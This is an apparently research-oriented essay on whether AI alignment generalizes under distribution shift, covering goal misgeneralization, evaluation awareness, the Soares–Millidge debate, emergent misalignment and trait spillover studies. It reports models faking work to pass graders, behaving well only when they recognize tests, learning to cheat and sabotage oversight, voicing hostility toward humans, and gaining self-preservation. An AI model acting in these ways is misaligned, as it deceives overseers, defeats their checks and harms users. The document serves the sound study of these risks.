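1. Training data often fit both the goal that developers intend and some proxy for it.
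2. A proxy can earn more reward in training than the intended goal does, and do harm later.
3. If a model can tell tests from real use, the shift between the two depends on the model.
4. The line describes average accuracy over many models, while safety often turns on rare acts of one model.

If all four hold, honesty or obedience to limits would behave more like tumor detection at a new hospital than like accuracy on re-collected photographs. This argument is an analogy based on experiments with game-playing programs, some simple arithmetic and a few studies of language models, not on a measured trend line for conduct.

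### Getting the coin or going right

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives its only reward, of 10, when it reaches a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, too many to memorize.

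The team then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" had brought exactly the same reward, and the agent's behavior fitted the second description. This is goal misgeneralization, a failure in which a model stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Write R for the intended reward, R′ for the reward that the proxy would earn, π for what the agent does, and π(R) for the behavior that maximizes R. Then

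in training: π ≈ π(R) ≈ π(R′)

in the new setting: π ≈ π(R′), but not π(R)

An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so measuring the failure requires a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with a trained agent and a crude program that only moves right and jumps at random. The crude program got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the trained agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. The team thinks it plausible that the trained agent did slightly better only because it died or got stuck less often. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

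To test whether such an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or is simply confused, Langosco and colleagues estimate the probability that a recorded path came from a goal-seeking agent rather than an arbitrary set of reflexes. In a small grid world, this probability was 0.9999 for an agent that walked reliably to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that wandered randomly until it stumbled on a memorized route. The team notes that the method becomes unworkable in large environments.

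A little extra information can change the outcome. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent pursued the coin far more often. Armstrong's team, whose company owns the method it tested, let its agent look at 50 of the new levels without rewards. This produced two candidate goals, and a person picked the right one. After further practice, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. The agent could already reach the coin, but the training levels lacked one piece of information, whether the coin was the goal. This is underspecification, as with the tissue slides, except that the models that fit the data differ in their goals.

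Varied training data does not prevent this failure on its own, since the 100,000 training levels varied in everything except the position of the coin. In another of Langosco's experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. The team then varied the cheese's position within a region in that corner during training, so that going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. The mouse kept going to the corner until the region was quite large.

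*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports similar behavior in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher was given ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it asked redundant questions, such as what 6 was when told to evaluate 6 + 2. The samples fitted both "ask for what you don't know" and "ask at least one question first". Shah and colleagues use "goal" only to describe behavior, without requiring that the model represent a goal internally.

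The premise has been shown for game agents and, in a harmless form, for a language model. It likely also holds for more important behavior, such as honesty, because developers can reward honesty only where they can check it. Those rewards fit "be honest" and "be honest where someone can check" equally well.

### When the proxy pays

If the proxy did as well as the intended goal in training, which one a model learned would be a matter of chance. The argument is stronger if the proxy does better, because training then selects for it.

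Shah's team describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, another player always took the correct route, and copying it was the quickest way to the reward. When the researchers substituted a player that took a wrong route, the agent followed it and collected penalty after penalty, although it could observe the penalties. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Getting stuck or acting at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, while competently following the wrong player scores well below zero. This is a reversed shortcut, since the feature that was most useful in training does the most damage after the shift.

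Safety researchers worry about a model that learns to please its grader. In an invented example, two models can each solve 80 tasks out of 100. On the other 20, the first admits failure and the second hands in faked work, half of which the grader accepts, so the first scores 80 and the second 90. In real use, where people rely on the results without grading them, the first passes on no faked work and the second passes on 20 faked results per 100 tasks. Across these two models, a higher score in the familiar setting goes with worse conduct in the new one.

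Whether training rewards a model for faking success depends on the grader. If the penalty for a detected fake equals the reward for a success, faking earns a positive reward on average only when more than half the fakes go undetected. A developer with careful graders can therefore remove the incentive for fakes those graders can catch, though a model may still learn to fake success where they can't detect it.

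A grader that rewards fakes is a different fault from the one in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues call the grader's fault reward misspecification, meaning that the agent scores highly on the reward its designers wrote, but the designers wrote the wrong reward. The difference matters less for forecasting, because the same grader usually produces the test score too, so the test contains the same error.

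Experiments in games have shown that agents can learn a proxy that earns reward in training and fails later. Sycophancy in language models is probably a mild version of this, since Ren and colleagues found that sycophancy grew with capability. The claim that the same process produces large-scale deception is a conjecture.

### When the shift depends on the model

In Miller and colleagues' Gaussian setting, the points fall on a line because the shift's direction is independent of what the classifiers have learned. Agents can violate this condition without hostile intent, because their actions change the inputs they encounter.

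Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes and tested it on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so collecting shields is sensible. After that, a trained agent has often destroyed all the monsters, and shields are useless, but the agent kept collecting them at the expense of apples. Its own skill at fighting monsters had led it into conditions it rarely met in training. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had experienced a world without monsters, behaved almost identically to one trained on the full 200.

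In a second grid world, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While the agent was clumsy, its reward kept rising as it got better at chopping. Once it was skilled enough, it cleared the forest in most runs and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, creates the dependence in a different way. Tests differ from real use in many small features, such as tidy prompts or implausible scenarios. A model whose behavior responds to those features is sensitive to the specific changes that occur between testing and real use.

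Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share m of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests, and that it recognizes a share r of tests. If it never mistakes real use for a test, then

misconduct rate in tests = m × (1 − r)

misconduct rate in use = m

If two models each misbehave 2% of the time in use but never in tests they recognize, one that recognizes no tests will misbehave in 2% of them, and one that recognizes 99% will misbehave in 0.02%. Test results can also rank models in the wrong order. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time in use and recognizes no tests will misbehave in 1% of them, while one that misbehaves 3% of the time in use and recognizes 99% of tests will misbehave in 0.03%. The second model looks about thirty times better in tests but is three times worse in use.

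The calculation gives the same numbers for a model that has no plan to deceive and is merely more careful when a prompt looks like an exam. A possible remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from use, which lowers r and brings the test rate closer to the true rate.

The grid worlds show that an agent's own behavior can create the shift. Researchers have also measured evaluation awareness in language models, and some of those models' behavior probably depends on it. How much their behavior depends on it in ordinary use is much less certain. In the extreme case, a model would behave well in tests so that it can misbehave afterwards, but this remains a conjecture about models in general.

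### Average accuracy and rare acts

For the most regular shifts, Miller and colleagues conjecture that a line predicts every model's accuracy to within one percentage point. That is an excellent forecast for an image classifier. Nobody proposed this tolerance for conduct, where it would allow large differences in misbehavior. One percentage point is 1,000 cases in 100,000. If the line predicts good conduct in 99.5% of cases, a model that misbehaves 10 times in 100,000 and one that misbehaves 900 times are both within the tolerance.

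Most of the misconduct that safety researchers fear is rarer than 1%. If a model falsified its results in one task out of 10,000, a company that ran a million tasks a day would receive 100 falsified results daily, even though that rate is only a hundredth of the 1% tolerance.

The probit scale partly answers this objection because it stretches out very low rates of misconduct. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 familiar cases is at 4.26 on the probit scale. If misconduct followed a line with a slope of 0.7 and no offset, the model would be at 2.99 on unfamiliar cases, which means misbehaving in about 140 of every 100,000. Even if the model were 0.1 above or below the line, the rate would be between about 100 and 200 in 100,000, and a forecast accurate to within a factor of two would be very useful.

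But there is no evidence that the line extends that far. The ImageNet models that first suggested the probit scale came nowhere near 99.999% accuracy. A developer would also have to know the rate of misconduct in familiar cases, and to be 95% confident that it is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 such cases with no misconduct.

The line is also fitted across many models. An R² of 0.99 means that the models' distances from the line are small compared with the spread in accuracy between models, which may run from 40% to 99%. A single model's distance from the line can still be many times larger than the rate of misconduct in question.

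An act may also be rare because the conditions for it are rare, which an average rate hides. Langosco's team made the wall at the end of the CoinRun levels permeable, and the agent ran straight through it each of the 114 times it got there. It had never done so in training, because the walls there were solid. A classifier's mistakes are usually scattered over many unrelated pictures, but this behavior went from never to always when one condition changed, and every copy of the agent would presumably do the same.

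The arithmetic in this premise is certain, but it is likely at best that the worst misconduct is of this rare, triggered kind. Some behavior that developers worry about is not. Flattery, for example, is common enough for an average to describe it well.

### What could keep conduct on the line

Much bad behavior by language models comes from misunderstanding. A model that overlooks a restriction in a long set of instructions has misread them, and better models read better. Such behavior depends on the same abilities as ordinary accuracy, so it should carry over to new settings about as well as accuracy does. The correlations reported by Ren and colleagues fit this, since scores on benchmarks for recognizing moral norms and giving good replies rose with capability. Gopher also generalized correctly from two unknowns to one and three, and failed only where its examples did not determine the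 rule.

It is harder to say how much misconduct is of this kind. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of cases because it misreads the rule, and in another 0.5% despite reading it correctly. If each new generation cuts misreading tenfold and changes nothing else, the total falls from 5.5% to 1% and then to 0.55%. The first drop looks like the start of a steady trend, but by the third generation nearly all the remaining misconduct is the kind that better reading doesn't prevent. Early results like these would therefore be consistent with both optimistic and pessimistic forecasts.

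The closest thing to a measured trend line for conduct comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests, including tests of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), scheming, factuality and sycophancy. If good conduct in one setting predicted good conduct in another, the tests would rank the models similarly. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is weak but above the range of −0.019 to 0.029 that chance produced. The single factor that best summarized the tests accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with 70.8% for the 12 capability benchmarks of Ren and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the two sets of tests differ in size and in the models compared.

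The same work also contains the best evidence against this view. The team replaced 5% of a training mix with realistic conversations in which the model earned rewards for traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. Compared with a model trained on the usual mix with the same computing power, the new model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests from outside its training data, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three losses. When the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. The same conversations with rewards for general helpfulness brought no significant gains, so their content was not enough by itself.

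Here behavior did generalize in the intended direction, and well beyond the training domain. On a scatter plot, a rising line would join the two models. But both models were scored on tests, so any effect of evaluation awareness would be present in both sets of scores. Some gains also started from a low base. On one set of impossible coding problems, where the only way to pass is to cheat, the health-trained model's score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400 out of 1. Bad behavior learned in narrow training can also spread, as emergent misalignment shows, so broad generalization isn't good news in itself.

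### Two opposite predictions

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, holds that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects that an AI system will at some point become good enough outside its training distribution to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and that its alignment will turn out to be shallow at the same moment. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

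He reasons that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because one simple logical structure underlies them all. He compares this to a well that systems slide into. No comparable well draws a system toward the goals its developers prefer, because learning to think accurately doesn't determine what the system uses its thinking for. Capability also works against the constraints that developers have added, since a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down.

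His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who had more surviving descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire to that end. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex in order to have more descendants. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of this debate, describes the new knowledge and options that people created as a self-generated distribution shift, like the cleared forest on a larger scale. It also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's explanation that abilities survived the shift and goals did not because a wrong belief leads to failed predictions, while a goal that merely differs from the intended one does not.

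The evolution analogy rests on a single case, and critics object that natural selection was not an intelligent designer. Soares accepts that people can foresee these difficulties and adjust their training, which gives them a better chance than evolution had. The review describes the analogy as a poor one for AI training and uses a different one, but its conclusions are still mostly pessimistic.

Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse. His starting point is a remark in a paper on training language models from human feedback, that the model which judges outputs usually generalizes better than the one which produces them. He gives several reasons to believe this holds widely:

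- Reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training, are often small additions on top of the main model and seem easy to train.
- A judge that is uncertain can assume the worst and do fairly well, whereas an agent that has to achieve something must handle uncertainty precisely.
- Checking is generally easier than producing, as with mathematical proofs.
- People's problems come mostly from not knowing what they want or being unable to get it, and seldom from mistaking bad outcomes for good ones.
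- Children know what they want long before they can bring it about.

These points rest on a claim about pretraining. People write about their values constantly, so a model that learns to predict text learns those values with little extra training. Steering events in the real world is harder to learn, and Millidge cited the struggles of AI agents as evidence. Agents have improved a great deal since he wrote in May 2024, so that observation now carries less weight than the others.

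Evidence from classifiers and games raises objections to some of Millidge's reasons. Assuming the worst when uncertain helps only if the model detects its uncertainty, which the classifiers that confidently mislabeled blond men did not. CoinRun provides a small test of whether the judge generalizes better. The agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. On 950 images, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. It valued the spot next to the wall, but the actor ran past that spot, so the two had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. Millidge could fairly answer that the critic was trained only on CoinRun, without any human writing from which to learn what coins are for.

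A child's wants do carry over to new situations, as Millidge says, but they are the child's own. Soares uses the same wants as an example of failure because they don't match what natural selection "rewarded". The two writers are partly answering different questions. Millidge asks whether a system can recognize good outcomes in new situations, and Soares asks whether it will pursue the outcomes its makers had in mind. A system could do the first without doing the second.

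Millidge raises related caveats. He says he does not fully understand how values get from a judge into the part of an agent that acts on habit, and that an agent which optimizes directly against its reward model may find inputs that fool it. Soares says in advance that a language model's success at moral questions is not much evidence either way.

### An observation that would separate them

Since both writers expect models to become better at moral questions, such scores cannot decide between them. A useful experiment would compare how much ability and how much good conduct a model keeps in a new setting:

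ability kept = success rate in the new setting / success rate in the familiar one

conduct kept = rate of good conduct in the new setting / rate in the familiar one

Suppose a model keeps 90% of its ability off distribution. On Millidge's view, it should keep at least that share of its good conduct, say 95%, and should fail at the task before it misjudges what counts as a good result. On Soares's view, good conduct should fall further than ability, say to 50%, and this gap should appear, perhaps suddenly, as models become more capable.

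The comparison is informative only if the models differ in capability but had the same alignment training, because a developer's extra effort would otherwise hide the effect of capability. It must measure what the model does when a proxy and the intended goal diverge, since the two lead to the same behavior everywhere else. The model must also be unable to tell that it is being tested. Having the same model judge a record of its own actions would help. Accurate judgments of bad actions would support Millidge's view of judging and Soares's view of acting, while inaccurate judgments would be direct evidence against Millidge's view.

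Even a clean result in favor of Millidge could be consistent with Soares's prediction, which concerns systems that generalize much further than those he had seen. The review traces part of the dispute to the two sides imagining different systems, with different degrees of autonomy and human supervision. Soares says he could change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his model, or if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn. He cannot specify the thresholds beforehand but hopes to recognize them when he sees them. He adds that a full superintelligence that stayed aligned would convince him, but too late to affect what he works on.

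## When training changes one behavior, can its effect on others be predicted?

Soares and Millidge disagree about systems that nobody has built yet, but researchers can test a smaller version of their dispute now. They can train a language model to change one behavior, then measure the effect on behaviors that the training data did not cover. If these side effects are regular, a developer could test a few behaviors and predict the others.

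### A model trained to write insecure code

The best-known side effect came to light in 2025, when Jan Betley of the research group Truthful AI and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples. Every example contained a security hole that the user wasn't warned about, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA* reports that, in the results the team later published in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. The rate of misaligned answers was 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, according to Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*.

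Some answers recommended violence against a spouse. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) opens with an exchange in which a researcher asked for three philosophical thoughts and the model replied that AIs should rule the world.

Betley's team measured misconduct by asking the models open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and having another language model grade the replies. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI with 44 of these questions and a stricter grader, which counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wanting more power did not count. Because the questions were likely to elicit bad answers, a rate of 20% doesn't estimate how often such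 a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

The effect also occurs outside code. The OpenAI team wrote sets of 6,000 questions in areas such as health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers for each set. Training GPT-4o on any of the wrong answer sets made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct ones did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

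Researchers already knew that extra training can weaken a model's safety behavior, even when the training data are harmless. That would lead us to expect weaker refusals, not hostility toward people, and it doesn't explain why correct advice had no such effect. Wang's team attributes the surprise to a conceptual mismatch between how a person would describe the training ("producing insecure code") and the result ("being generally evil"), since the first description doesn't suggest the second. In a comment in *Nature*, which Pulzo quotes, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that machine learning now produces phenomena that do not fit the field's theoretical frameworks.

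### Malicious, or only unfiltered?

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a replication of the GPT-4o experiment and disputes that the fine-tuned model is misaligned. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the new model proposed mandatory kindness and a global network of empathy centers. The post argues that the original GPT-4o would never have written this, but that the answer is idealistic rather than nefarious. On this reading, fine-tuning removes the polish that developers add to a pretrained model and exposes whatever is underneath, good or bad.

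Wang's team repeated the training on wrong advice with a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which had learned to answer every request and had never learned to refuse. If emergent misalignment were only a missing filter, this model should have shown it before this training. It scored 7% on the misalignment test at that point, because of bad answers in a few narrow areas, and became broadly misaligned only after the training. However, the helpful-only model had still learned to act as an assistant, so the experiment removed only one of its filters.

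The workshop paper *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they came from. On 320 questions about harmful subjects, the questions that drew worse answers from the pretrained model also tended to draw worse answers from the misaligned one, but the correlation averaged only 0.30. Typical scores also differed significantly between the two kinds of model in every comparison. A return to the pretrained state may therefore be part of emergent misalignment, but it is not all of it.

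### Learning to cheat

Reward hacking is more realistic than training on deliberately bad advice, because a model can discover it without help. In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat in a production setting. The cheating generalized to broad misalignment, according to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026).

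In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned as measured by the 44-question test, but they did become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. The difference in results may be due partly to the training and partly to the tests. A developer who relied only on the 44 questions, which test for malice in conversation, would have wrongly concluded that learning to cheat had no side effects.

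### How much training, and on which examples

Within a single experiment, the side effect can be fairly regular. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad data and tracked the training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts its training examples. In most cases, broad misalignment rose logarithmically as the loss fell, so a model that had learned the narrow lesson better behaved worse in general. The researchers then varied the learning schedule to look for a run that learned the lesson equally well but behaved better in general, and found none that differed meaningfully. The relation did not hold on some data, where the loss dropped quickly and then stayed flat.

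Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, show how much the outcome depends on the particular training examples. They trained OLMo 3, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. They estimated each example's influence by comparing the direction it pushes the model's weights with the direction that makes misaligned answers more likely. To check the estimates, they removed examples and retrained the model 12 times for each selection.

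| Training examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 | about 45% |
| Without a random fifth | about 45% |
| Without the most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Without the least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The contrast was larger with less data. Training on 295 examples, 5% of the total, produced up to 60% misaligned answers with one selection of examples and 20% with another. Both sets would fit the description "bad career advice", so a forecast based on the description alone would be far off for at least one of them.

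Harmfulness ratings did little to identify which examples of bad advice caused misalignment. A classifier that rates harmfulness could separate bad advice from good almost perfectly, but when all the advice was bad, removing the fifth it rated most harmful hardly changed the misalignment rate. Every Qwen, Llama and OLMo model tested became misaligned on the same data, but the most influential examples differed from model to model. Influence scores worked best when they came from the same model that was to be retrained.

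Paulo's results also suggest that more training on the narrow task does not always make general behavior worse. Training on a random 5% of the data produced slightly more misalignment than training on the full set.

### Twenty-four traits, four methods, three models

Emergent misalignment is a side effect that researchers found by chance. Hunter and colleagues set out to map side effects systematically. They chose 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking, care for animals, honesty and humility, and compliance with harmful requests, and wrote a test for each. A language model judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. The researchers also removed or rewrote questions that touched on several traits at once, since these would make side effects appear where there were none.

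They then raised one trait at a time by one of four methods:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that tells the model to show the trait
- eight sample answers placed before the question
- fine-tuning on 50 sample answers
- reinforcement learning, with the judge's score for the trait as the reward

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, the base version of the same model, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. After each run, the team scored the changed model on all 24 traits. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

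S(A → B) = score for B after raising A − score for B before

To compute a score for B, the team first converts each judge score s into logit((s + 0.5)/101), where logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Like the probit scale, this stretches both ends of the range, so a rise from 95 to 99 counts about as much as a rise from 50 to 80. The score for B is the average of these values over the test questions, divided by their standard deviation across the model's versions. If a model scored 20 on every question for B and the standard deviation were 1.5, a spillover of +0.84 would raise its scores to about 47.

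Side effects were usually smaller than the intended change. In the 237 runs that noticeably changed the trait they trained, the average absolute effect on other traits was about a quarter of the effect on the trained trait. Stronger training on the target trait tended to produce larger side effects (rank correlation 0.45). The ratio was similar for all methods, but it doesn't show which other traits were affected.

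### What predicted the side effects

The table compares forecasts of the spillover from fine-tuning, meaning which other traits change and in which direction. Each forecast is scored by its rank correlation with the observed spillover. The last column converts that correlation into the chance of correctly picking the larger of two side effects, assuming forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

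| Forecast based on | Rank correlation | Chance of ordering two side effects correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 | 76% |
| A system prompt for the same trait, same model | 0.58 | 70% |
| Average effect of training on all the *other* traits | 0.58 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning on the same trait, same model | 0.42 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5's judgment, best versions | about 0.35 | 62% |
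| Fine-tuning on neutral text | 0.34 | 62% |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 | 61% |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 | 58% |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 | 56% |

By the same conversion, a line with an R² of 0.99 would put two results in the right order about 97% of the time. Even the best forecast here is far less precise than the accuracy-on-the-line relationship.

The forecast that uses the average effect of training on all the other traits is the same whether the developer trained a model to take risks or to be humble, yet it did as well as a system prompt for the right trait. Hunter's team uses "drift" to mean the change that training for different traits has in common. On Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning for almost anything tended to make the model claim sentience more often, refuse fewer harmful requests and care less about the user. The pattern of drift had a correlation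 of 0.88 with the difference between the assistant and its base version. Fine-tuning thus seems to undo some of what made the model an assistant, whatever else it teaches.

Drift could also explain part of the 0.71, if other models drift in similar ways. The models also trained on the same demonstrations, and any written answer shows more than one trait. In an earlier experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model on neutral answers written by three other models. Its traits moved toward the writer's, with correlations of 0.90, 0.71 and 0.38 for the three writers. Part of the effect of "training for cooperation" therefore comes from who wrote the cooperative answers, and the 0.71 across models may be lower when a developer changes the data as well as the model.

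Claude Opus 5.5 made its forecasts from descriptions of the experiment and the tests, without seeing results. The researchers had it assume different theories of generalization, but none clearly beat asking it to use any method or to follow its intuition. The study doesn't include forecasts by people experienced with such experiments, which would be a natural comparison.

The results also call for caution because Hunter and colleagues, working in a mentored research program, ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so random variation between runs is unknown. One language model judged all the answers, although a second judge agreed well with it on a sample of 1,200. The team excluded runs in which the trained trait hardly changed, and these were mostly attempts to strengthen traits such as agreeableness and care for the user or for animals. The study therefore provides less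 evidence about this kind of training, which developers of assistants might find most useful.

### Good traits with bad side effects

Fine-tuning for cooperation had the most striking results. It raised compliance with requests to harm, sabotage or retaliate against someone by 0.84, averaged over the three models. It also raised punitiveness by 0.62 and lowered both agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52. Cooperative people tend to be kind, so a forecast based on human psychology was wrong about the direction of all four changes.

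A model trained to cooperate may also cooperate with people who want help with something harmful, but this after-the-fact explanation would not account for the loss of agreeableness. Drift from fine-tuning probably contributes as well. On Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on other traits raised harmful compliance by 0.56 on average, so cooperation training may account for only part of the reported increase.

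Other traits with a good or neutral reputation also had worrying side effects:

| Fine-tuning for | Raised | By |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Ethics based on good character | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

Developers could look for such links by training a model to be spiteful and seeing which harmless traits change, then avoid those traits in ordinary training. This requires side effects to be roughly symmetric, and under fine-tuning they were not. Training for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but training for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. Under reinforcement learning, the effect in one direction predicted the reverse effect much better, with a correlation of 0.56.

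Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found similar side effects when they trained models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models became more sycophantic and made substantially more errors.

### Reading the forecast from a model's internals

Hunter's best forecast needs at least one other model that someone has already fine-tuned and tested. Liu and colleagues looked for forecasts that a developer could make before any such training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its models should behave, and trained four base models from two families on 49 of those values, one at a time. They used two methods separately. One was fine-tuning on answers that follow the value, and the other was preference training, which teaches a model to prefer whichever of two answers fits the value better.

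The test scenarios force a choice between two actions, each of which serves a different value. If a model acts in line with value v₂ at rate a before training on v₁, and at rate a′ afterward, the generalization from v₁ to v₂ is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise

For example, a rise from 60% to 70% closes a quarter of the remaining gap and gives G = 0.25. A fall from 60% to 45% gives G = −0.25.

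Measuring each value inside the model before training, as Liu's team did, predicted G better than comparing written descriptions of the values. One of the best methods collects answers that follow a value and answers that oppose it, and takes the difference between the model's average internal activations on the two sets. The closer these differences were for two values, the more training on one tended to raise the other. Methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45 with G. The similarity of the written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05, although values with similar meanings, such as honesty and transparency, might be expected to rise together.

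Any method that treats the link between two values as the same in both directions could reach a correlation with G of at most 0.89, the average correlation between G and a symmetrized copy of itself. If rank correlations behave roughly like ordinary ones, this ceiling implies a correlation of about 0.58 between the effect of v₁ on v₂ and the effect of v₂ on v₁. This is far more symmetry than Hunter's team found with fine-tuning. The two studies differ in models, data and tests, so it is unclear which result a developer should expect.

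Liu and colleagues also used the measurements to predict how often models would return to their trained values after appearing to violate them. They trained one model on each of 64 sets of six values, then inserted a message into the conversation in which the model seemed to have already acted against its values. Models whose values were more similar internally returned to them more often (a correlation of 0.43). The similarity of the values' written descriptions did not predict this.

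A model's internals also help forecast emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variation in how safely the fine-tuned model answered different questions.

### One factor behind 37 behaviors

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports something close to a single quality governing all good conduct. If a single quality did govern it, there would be little need to forecast how training one behavior affects others. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors. The scenarios put models under pressure, for example from a user who claims expertise to defend a bad business plan. Another language model scored each answer from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary), and its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters on a sample of 50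 scenarios.

Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on the rest. Among the correlations between behaviors, 95.3% were positive, and their average was 0.54. A single factor accounted for 60.2% of the variation and the next for 7.8%. Strategic deception had a correlation of 0.963 with the main factor, so that factor explains about 93% of the variation between models on that behavior.

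Self-preservation was the one exception, with a loading of −0.113, which means the factor accounts for only about 1% of the variation in that behavior. The negative sign is also hard to interpret. Petrova and Burden take it to mean that better-aligned models show less self-preservation, but on a scale where 5 is exemplary, it would mean that those models handled the self-preservation scenarios slightly worse. It is safer to conclude that a model's general score is almost no help in predicting self-preservation.

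The single factor conflicts with OpenAI's comparison of its own models, where results on different alignment tests were only weakly related. The results may differ because Petrova and Burden compared models from many developers, whose capabilities and safety efforts vary widely, and used one judge to score all the behaviors on the same scale. Their factor also correlated at 0.72 with a general index of capabilities, so capability could account for about half of its variance, as it does for many safety benchmarks. With 24 models and 37 behaviors, the factor may be unstable, as they acknowledge.

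More importantly, the factor describes how finished models differ, not how training changes them. A developer may work on honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation at the same time, and the three will then rise together even if training on one does nothing for the others. Petrova and Burden raise this possibility themselves. Hunter's experiments, which changed one trait at a time, produced three factors rather than a single factor of good conduct. These were nearly the same in all three models and together explained about half of the variation. One combined narcissism, claims of superintelligence, appetite for risk, power-seeking and sycophancy. Another had agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness and spite at the other. The last combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics.

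### Personas as an explanation

The Persona Selection Model, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic proposed in 2026, is the most developed account of why training one behavior can change others. In this account, a language model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of characters. Later training shifts the model toward the characters it can already imitate who would plausibly have written the training examples, and the model takes on their other traits too.

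A made-up example shows why training on a narrow behavior could have broad effects. Suppose that a model gives 99.9% of the weight to a helpful assistant, who would hide a security hole in 1% of programs, and 0.1% to a malicious character, who would do so in 50%. Each program with a hidden hole is 50 times as likely to come from the malicious character. By Bayes' rule, the malicious character's weight rises to about 5% after one such program, 71% after two and 99% after three. Real training takes far more examples, but the weight shifts in the same direction. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a lesson, both characters would have written it, so the weights would not have changed. Consistent with this, Betley's team found that models did not become broadly misaligned when the training examples stated an educational purpose.

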